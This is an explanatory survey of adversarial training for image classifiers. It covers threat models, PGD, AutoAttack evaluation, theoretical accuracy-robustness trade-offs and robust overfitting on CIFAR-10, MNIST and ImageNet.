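# What adversarial training costs in accuracy, fairness, robustness to shifted data and generalisation

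## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and the measures used

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the small change to each example that most increases the current model's error, and the model then learns from the altered example. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes too faint for a person to notice. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a leading defence.

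Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained ones, and those mistakes can affect some classes or groups of people more than others. Adversarial training also changes how well a model performs on data unlike its training data, and it tends to widen the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

### Classifiers, losses and threat models

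A deep classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights (θ). It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the scores favour the correct label y and large when they do not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes −log of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Standard training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the training set many times.

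An attacker can run the same calculation on the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to change each one to increase the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a model classifies an image x correctly, an adversarial example for x is a valid image z, at a distance of at most ε from x, that the model puts in a different class.

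The definition depends on the distance measure, which together with ε makes up the threat model. In the ℓ∞ threat model, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. In the ℓ2 threat model, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

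Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size, in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has well over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for the two CIFAR datasets is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker change every value by about 2.3 steps or a single value by half the range. For ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers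 chose these limits so that no change within them alters the image's true label. They also call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since real images vary in many other ways.

### The min-max objective and one step of training

The modern form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem:

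$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,W(\theta; x, y)\,\big], \quad\text{where}\quad W(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S}\, L(\theta; x+\delta, y)$$

For one image and one setting of the weights, the inner maximum W is the highest loss L that any perturbation δ in the allowed set S can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of W over the data distribution D as low as possible. Standard training is the special case in which S contains only the zero perturbation. In practice, training uses the average over the training set in place of the average over D.

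Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Pull back to the limit any value that has gone further than ε from the original (the "projection").
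4. Repeat the previous two operations until there have been K moves.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and update the weights once.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size α = 2 within ε = 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst perturbation, because that gradient also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss did fall steadily in their experiments. They also checked the attack by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better,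 though they granted that isolated, worse perturbations might exist.

Adversarial training aims for few wrong answers under attack, but it uses cross-entropy as its objective because the number of wrong answers changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that this substitution voids the guarantee of robustness. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so adjusting the weights to lower it pushes the error down too. But the attacker tries to raise the bound, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause a mistake.

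Adversarial training with K-step PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, because each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported training times of 780 minutes for a standard CIFAR-10 model and 5,418 minutes for one trained with seven-step PGD.

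Faster versions of adversarial training exist, but they can fail. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaced the seven moves with a single large one from a random start. They trained a CIFAR-10 model this way in six minutes, and it classified 45% of test images correctly under PGD. When they enlarged the single move to 16/255, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 86%. The network had become robust only to the one-step attack, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues later found that plain one-step training still ended with 0% accuracy under strong attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

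### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Since leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

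The comparison by Shafahi and colleagues gives a typical pair of figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (seven-step PGD) | 87.25% | 45.84% |

The standard model misclassifies every image under attack. The adversarially trained model classifies nearly half of them correctly, but its error rate on ordinary images is almost 13%, compared with 5% for the standard model, or about 780 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts and based their training method, TRADES, on this split. The adversarially trained model's error under attack is about 54%. Roughly 13 points come from images it gets wrong even without an attack,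 and the other 41 come from images it gets right until they are perturbed. Larger networks and more training data have since improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images.

Computing the true robust accuracy is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers estimate the figure in such a table by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. The network may classify an image correctly because no harmful perturbation exists or because the attack failed to find one. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

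Some models defeat an attack without being robust, most often because the gradient that the attack follows is hidden. Croce and Hein show how this can happen when the attack uses cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it doesn't change the network's decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, an attack that used cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while a set of more varied attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

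That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that nobody has to tune it. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that chooses its own step size, starting with large moves and halving them when fewer than three-quarters of recent moves have raised the loss;
- the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot affect;
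- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 published models that had no random component. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for that one the difference was 0.03 points. It fell by more than ten points for 13 models, and one defence went from 31.4% to zero. The network of Mądry and colleagues dropped comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

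RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. The accuracy measured under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench excludes models of kinds known to make standard attacks fail, such as those with random components, and invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. *Adversarial Frontiers* also repeats an older warning that testing at one fixed ε can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Not every paper that cites AutoAttack runs all of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a lighter version that uses a quarter of the test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and omits FAB. Its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, so a gap of that size between two papers may come from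 the test alone.

### What "trade-off" can mean

Researchers commonly call the drop from 95% to 87% a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The term can refer to three different claims, and any remedy depends on which one is true.

One claim is that the data distribution itself can prevent any classifier from scoring high on both measures, whatever the training method and however much data it had. This would happen if the most useful clues to the label were ones that an attacker can overwrite within the budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the conflict is "an inherent trait of the data distribution itself". Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the exact trade-off frontier for a simple statistical model.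 In that model, even with unlimited data and computing power, lowering the error under attack past a certain point requires accepting more error on clean inputs.

Another explanation is that a classifier both accurate and robust exists, but the training sample is too small to find it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied a linear problem in which the true function makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. Adding perturbed examples with correct labels could still raise the error on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, they found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the training set grew, as this explanation predicts. Scarce data can make robustness very hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for some families of tasks,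 every task has a perfectly robust classifier and perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

The remaining possibility is a defect in the algorithm or the class of models. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes were never closer than 0.21 in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They argue that a classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust, and that the trade-off is "a consequence of current robustness methods". The substitute loss that Robey and colleagues criticise would be one such defect, and a network that is too small would be another. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the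 task from unperturbed images.

These explanations can be true at the same time, and they can be hard to separate. In the model Javanmard and colleagues analysed, adversarial training falls short of the frontier on finite data but approaches it as the data grow, so a loss measured at any one sample size may be partly inherent and partly removable with more data.

Comparing published models does not settle the matter either. RobustBench plots 54 CIFAR-10 models by clean and robust accuracy, but they differ in architecture, training method and the use of extra data, which tends to raise both scores. In some pairs, the model with higher clean accuracy is also more robust, while in others it is less robust. In Croce and Hein's results, a model trained with additional data beats that of Mądry and colleagues on both measures, with 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. Another has still higher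 clean accuracy, 92.80%, but only 29.35% robust accuracy. A correlation across such a collection, positive or negative, is compatible with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one factor, such as the size of the training set, and hold the rest fixed.

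## Clean accuracy: must a robust classifier be less accurate?

How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs depends on the perturbation budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks of three sizes and tested each version at the size it had trained on:

| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
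| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

They also tried leaving half of each training batch unperturbed. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, training with perturbations of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) did not reduce clean accuracy, while perturbations of up to 0.3 reduced it by about two points.

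Larger models and better methods have not closed the gap. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with standard ones, reports clean accuracies of 82–94% for robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 50–84% for robust ImageNet models at 4/255. Its reference figure for standard ImageNet models is 93.58%. Some of that difference may come from architecture or extra training data, but part of the loss could be unavoidable, as it is in the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

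### A task in which accuracy rules out robustness

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, so its sign matches y only slightly more than half the time. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, where ε is at least 2η.

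With d = 900, η = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/30. The expected value of the average is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the correct sign for about 99.9% of inputs.

An attacker can subtract 0.2 from every weak feature of an input with y = +1. Each weak feature's mean then drops from +0.1 to −0.1, and the average of these features has the correct sign only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

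| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best possible use of all features | 99.95% | about 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The middle row is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class for every input and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. It weights the strong feature correctly, but 900 weak features together outweigh that feature.

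Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict holds for every classifier. Two rates describe any classifier's behaviour here. Let A be the rate at which it answers against both the strong and weak features when they favour the same class, and let B be the rate at which its answer matches the strong feature when they favour different classes.

On clean inputs the weak features always come from the correct class. With probability p the strong feature agrees with them, and the classifier errs at rate A. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs whenever it goes with that feature, at rate B:

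$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B$$

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. With probability p the strong feature is now right and the weak ones are wrong, so the classifier is correct at rate B. With probability 1 − p both are wrong, and the classifier is correct only when it answers against both:

$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = pB + (1-p)A$$

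Conflicts between the two sources make up only 5% of clean inputs but 95% of attacked ones. To beat 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to side with the weak features in most conflicts, and under attack that is nearly always the wrong choice. If the clean error is at most δ, the first equation limits B, and since p is at least one half, the second then gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

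With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches. The bound holds for any training method, amount of data or type of classifier.

In the same task, Tsipras and colleagues show that standard training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) yields over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, because the attacker can more than cancel its contribution. The result is the best robust classifier, so the loss of clean accuracy is inherent in the task.

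Real images contain something like the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* similarly reports that CIFAR-10 images can be classified accurately using only directions in pixel space that hold a tiny share of the images' variation, though a small perturbation can overwrite the information in those directions.

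But the theorem also assumes that robust features don't fully determine the label. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls because an attacked input from one class can look exactly like a clean input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, and no classifier can label both correctly.

In any dataset where no clean input of one class lies within ε of a clean input of another, robustness forces no loss of clean accuracy. Correcting a classifier's answers on the clean inputs cannot lower its robust accuracy, because every attacked input that a correction affects belongs to the same class as the corrected input. Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs therefore depends on how close together the classes lie.

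### How far apart are image classes?

Yang and colleagues measured this in four datasets using the ℓ∞ distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into broad classes such as dog and bird.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
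| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

All these distances exceed 2ε, but for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first had to exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

They then prove that such a gap is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the data distribution never produces two images of different classes less than 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image the distribution can produce. An image moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so this classifier makes no errors on clean images or images perturbed by less than r. The CIFAR-10 distances correspond to an r of about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't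 meet the condition because its normally distributed variables can take any value, so its two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues' case against an inherent trade-off is weakest where it generalises from a sample to a distribution. Their theorem concerns every image the distribution could produce, but they measured only the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this, and argue that any close pairs of images from different classes that exist must be too rare to matter on the test sets.

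In high dimensions, though, a sample can look well separated when the distribution is not. Among 60,000 examples drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, any two of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, because there are 900 noisy features. That is fifteen times the budget of 0.2, a wider margin than the factor of seven in CIFAR-10. The task would therefore pass as separated by this measurement, yet the theorem rules out any classifier that is more than 95% accurate and also robust to any useful degree. A classifier that stored all 60,000 examples could be both accurate and robust on those examples, but not both on new ones.

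The measurements therefore don't settle whether CIFAR-10 has an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognise most objects in photographs and small perturbations rarely confuse them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle clues that people ignore. If so, people resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is robust but falls a few points short of the highest possible clean accuracy.

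### Perturbations that change the true class

Robust accuracy is a sensible goal only if the label stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the label can become wrong. In the usual adversarial example, a failure of sensitivity, the model's prediction changes although the true class does not. They study failures of invariance, in which a small perturbation changes the true class but not the model's prediction. If a perturbation within the allowed size ε turns a 3 into a 5, adversarial training teaches the model to classify that 5 as a 3.

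They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, then altered the original to look more like that image while staying within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

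| Budget ε | Automatic alterations that changed the human label | Manual alterations that changed the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even a model with proven robustness can misclassify many of these images. One published model was proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the 50 images edited by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but in it a correct answer is one that matches the original label, even if that label no longer fits the altered image.

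Robust training made this failure more common. When people gave a new label to an image altered by up to 0.3, an ordinary network also gave it that label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did.

The result also changes the meaning of Yang and colleagues' theorem. The distances they measured on MNIST give an r of about 0.37, so their ideal classifier would keep its original answer when a digit changes by 0.3. People would call that answer wrong for about a fifth of the automatically altered digits. The classes look far apart partly because the dataset lacks the images that lie between them. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, and that even an infinite dataset of such digits might never contain the altered images.

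The usual budgets for colour photographs are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the standard 8/255, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. But even the standard budget may be large enough to change what an image appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked people to label the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small study they estimate that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. This contradicts the assumption behind the standard budgets that no permitted change alters the true class, and it makes 100% robust accuracy the wrong target.

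But it does not explain the loss of clean accuracy, because a model can be wrong about images between two classes without losing accuracy on a test set that contains no such images. In the MNIST study, every robust model still agreed with people on 99% of the unaltered digits. Clean accuracy has to fall only when the attacker can turn inputs of one class into inputs that occur in another.

### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

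Even if an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, training may fail to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that training can fail in this way on a task in which the classes are perfectly separated.

Each input again has strong features and a weak one. The strong features are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The weak feature is +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny and the sign matches the label. A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy from that sign alone, but an attacker can set the weak feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to predict the label from the strong features, and because the rule is arbitrary, it can only do this by memorising the label of each combination.

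With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 strong features, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and no learning method can do better than chance on the rest. Robust accuracy therefore averages less than 51%, even though a classifier given the rule would be perfectly robust. Measuring the distance between classes would not reveal this difficulty, because inputs with different labels always differ by 2 in at least one feature.

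The visual rules that separate cats from dogs are surely more regular than the rule in this task, which is as patternless as a rule can be. The proof shows only that the existence of a robust, accurate classifier doesn't guarantee that training will find one. But trained networks do show a related problem. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit its training data but generalised poorly, classifying 99.84% of the clean training images correctly and only 83.51% of the clean test images.

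The classifier might also lie outside the class of functions that training searches. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that the trade-off may come from using classifiers that are too simple. Its first example has n features, each of which equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5.

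With 40,000 features, adding them up and taking the sign is correct more than 99.99% of the time on clean inputs. The total averages about 800 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 200, but the attacker can move it by 20,000. No other linear classifier (one that takes the sign of a weighted sum) is robust either. Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the whole attack, so the classifier is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

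Anyone who studied only linear classifiers on this task would see a trade-off. A sum over more features is more accurate on clean inputs and easier to attack. For sums in which every feature has a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

$$(\text{error under attack}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant γ that does not depend on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach one. The conflict looks like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved, but here it disappears as soon as the classifier may round its inputs.

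Robustness can require much more than a small addition like rounding. In Nakkiran's second example, a fragile feature reveals the answer, as in the coin-flip task, but no fast program can compute the underlying rule much better than by guessing. A robust classifier exists, but it needs exponentially more computing time than one that is only accurate. More training data would not help, because the difficulty lies in computing the rule.

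Neural networks are much more flexible than weighted sums, so Nakkiran's explanation may not apply to them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change could still fit their training images robustly, which is some evidence against the explanation. But classifying new images robustly may take a far larger network than fitting a training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that the required sizes can differ exponentially, even when the classes are well separated. If the data vary in only k underlying ways, the size needed for new images still grows exponentially with k. The paper conjectures that this size requirement, not a flaw in current algorithms, explains the drop in robust accuracy on test images, but no experiment has established that photographs require such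 large networks.

### How large is the unavoidable loss?

Even where clean accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, the conflict may be small. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) calculated its size for two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means. They compared the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy, both with full knowledge of the distribution, so neither a shortage of data nor a poor training method could affect the comparison.

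When all features are independent and equally noisy, the Bayes classifier weights each feature in proportion to its mean. The best robust classifier first moves every mean towards zero by ε, the most the attacker can take away, and drops any feature whose mean is within ε of zero. If all the useful features have the same mean and it exceeds ε, the proportions stay the same and robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find such symmetry hard to imagine in practice. They prove that without it, the loss of clean accuracy for small ε is at most a constant times ε², and that in some cases it is of that order. In those cases, halving a small ε cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart.

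That seems hard to reconcile with the five-point loss in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. A small change to their task resolves the puzzle. Keep the 900 weak features with mean 0.1, and replace the strong feature with a normal variable of mean 1.645 and variance 1, which on its own is also right 95% of the time. The whole task now fits the theory of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues. The clean errors of the best robust classifier are:

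| Budget ε | Clean error of the best robust classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% |
| 0.09 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 or more | 5% |

The loss is negligible at a budget of 0.05, but at 0.1 the attacker can cancel the weak features completely, so the robust classifier has to drop them and loses all the accuracy they provided. In this example, the ε² rule holds only for budgets below about 0.06. The unavoidable loss on CIFAR-10 could therefore be tiny or substantial, depending on whether a budget of 8/255 is enough to overwrite clues that the robust features cannot replace, which nobody has measured directly.

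The loss also depends on the distance measure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers on the same kind of data with unlimited training examples. Their attacker shifts the whole distribution of test inputs, within a limit on the average size of the change. They found a trade-off in general, but none when they measured the changes by the ℓ2 norm. The reason is easiest to see when the features are equally noisy and the attacker perturbs each input separately. An ℓ2 attacker can push any input a distance ε straight towards the boundary, whichever way the boundary faces. Every linear classifier therefore loses the same margin, and the one that is most accurate without an attack is also the most accurate under attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which does the most damage to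 classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

A more recent theorem, from *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), extends the analysis beyond normal distributions. Morris and colleagues ask how much of the loss that Nakkiran attributes to simple classifiers remains when the classifier may divide the input space in any way. They compare the regions that the Bayes classifier and the best robust classifier assign to the same class, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth.

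The boundary moves because an attacker can exploit any input within ε of it, so a robust classifier benefits from a shorter boundary even if this adds some clean errors. Suppose one class occupies a wedge with a sharp tip. Cutting off the tip at a distance r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces the error under attack by about εr. The added clean errors grow only as r³, because the tip is small and the two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no tip to cut and moves by only about ε.

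The theorem covers two-class problems in which both classes have smoothly varying densities and one clearly overtakes the other at the boundary. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for d features. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 colour values, and ε = 8/255, that bound is 0.999, so it is almost uninformative. In the new bounds, the exponent of ε does not depend on the dimension, although the constants still do.

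These bounds limit how far the boundary moves, not how many more errors the classifier makes. For a fixed distribution and a very small ε, the classes are almost equally likely between the old boundary and the new one, so a strip of width ε adds errors of order ε², as in the Gaussian case. But with many features, most of the data can lie within a short distance of the boundary. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, moving every weak feature by 0.1 brings the average to zero, so a typical input lies only about 0.1 from the averaging classifier's boundary in ℓ∞ distance. Shifting that boundary by 0.2 could change the answer for nearly every input. Their strong feature also takes only two values and so has no smooth density, which means the new theorem does not apply to their task or contradict their result. Morris and colleagues describe that result as one about linear classifiers, but its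 proof covers all classifiers.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with C between 3/2 and 3. Even at C = 3/2, with ten features and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁵ examples, and for CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 the number has almost 7,000 digits. A sharper proof might reduce C, but they expect the number to remain at least of the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$. The position of the robust boundary is unknown in advance, so every ball of radius ε in the input space would have to contain at least one training example.

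## Robust generalisation and robust overfitting

No real training set approaches the sizes in that theorem, and adversarially trained networks usually withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. The difference is the robust generalisation gap. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, define it for a given attack as

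$$\text{gap} = \text{robust accuracy on the training set} - \text{robust accuracy on the test set}$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images from CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size. After adversarial training with PGD, the network classified 49.5% of attacked test images correctly. The gap was 25.0 points, so it classified about 74.5% of attacked training images correctly. Training with TRADES gave a gap of 16.1 points and an accuracy of 53.2% on attacked test images.

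A small gap does not guarantee a good model. Standard training had a gap of zero in the same comparison because the network failed on every attacked image in both sets. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between a network's outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an image, had a gap of only 8.4 points and a robust test accuracy of 54.1%. But its clean accuracy was 74.0%, ten points below that of plain adversarial training.

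### The gap and three related problems

The gap is easy to confuse with three other problems, each of which shows up in a different comparison:

| Problem | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Loss of clean accuracy | Clean test accuracy after adversarial training and after standard training |
| Robust generalisation gap | Robust accuracy on training images and on test images, for the same model |
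| Robust overfitting | Robust test accuracy late in training and at its earlier peak |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training and under a stronger attack |

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy gradually falls on the test set while it still rises on the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and distinguished it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step training. A network that has collapsed fails against PGD even on its training images, so a stronger attack on those images is enough to detect the problem. Robust overfitting can be detected only on held-out images, because the network still does well on the training images.

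One-step adversarial training can suffer from either catastrophic overfitting or robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size from 10/255 to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared, but robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% during training.

### Why robustness can require more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack, and the second figure was roughly 50 points below its accuracy under attack in training. To find out whether a shortage of examples alone could cause such a gap, they analysed a task simple enough to solve mathematically.

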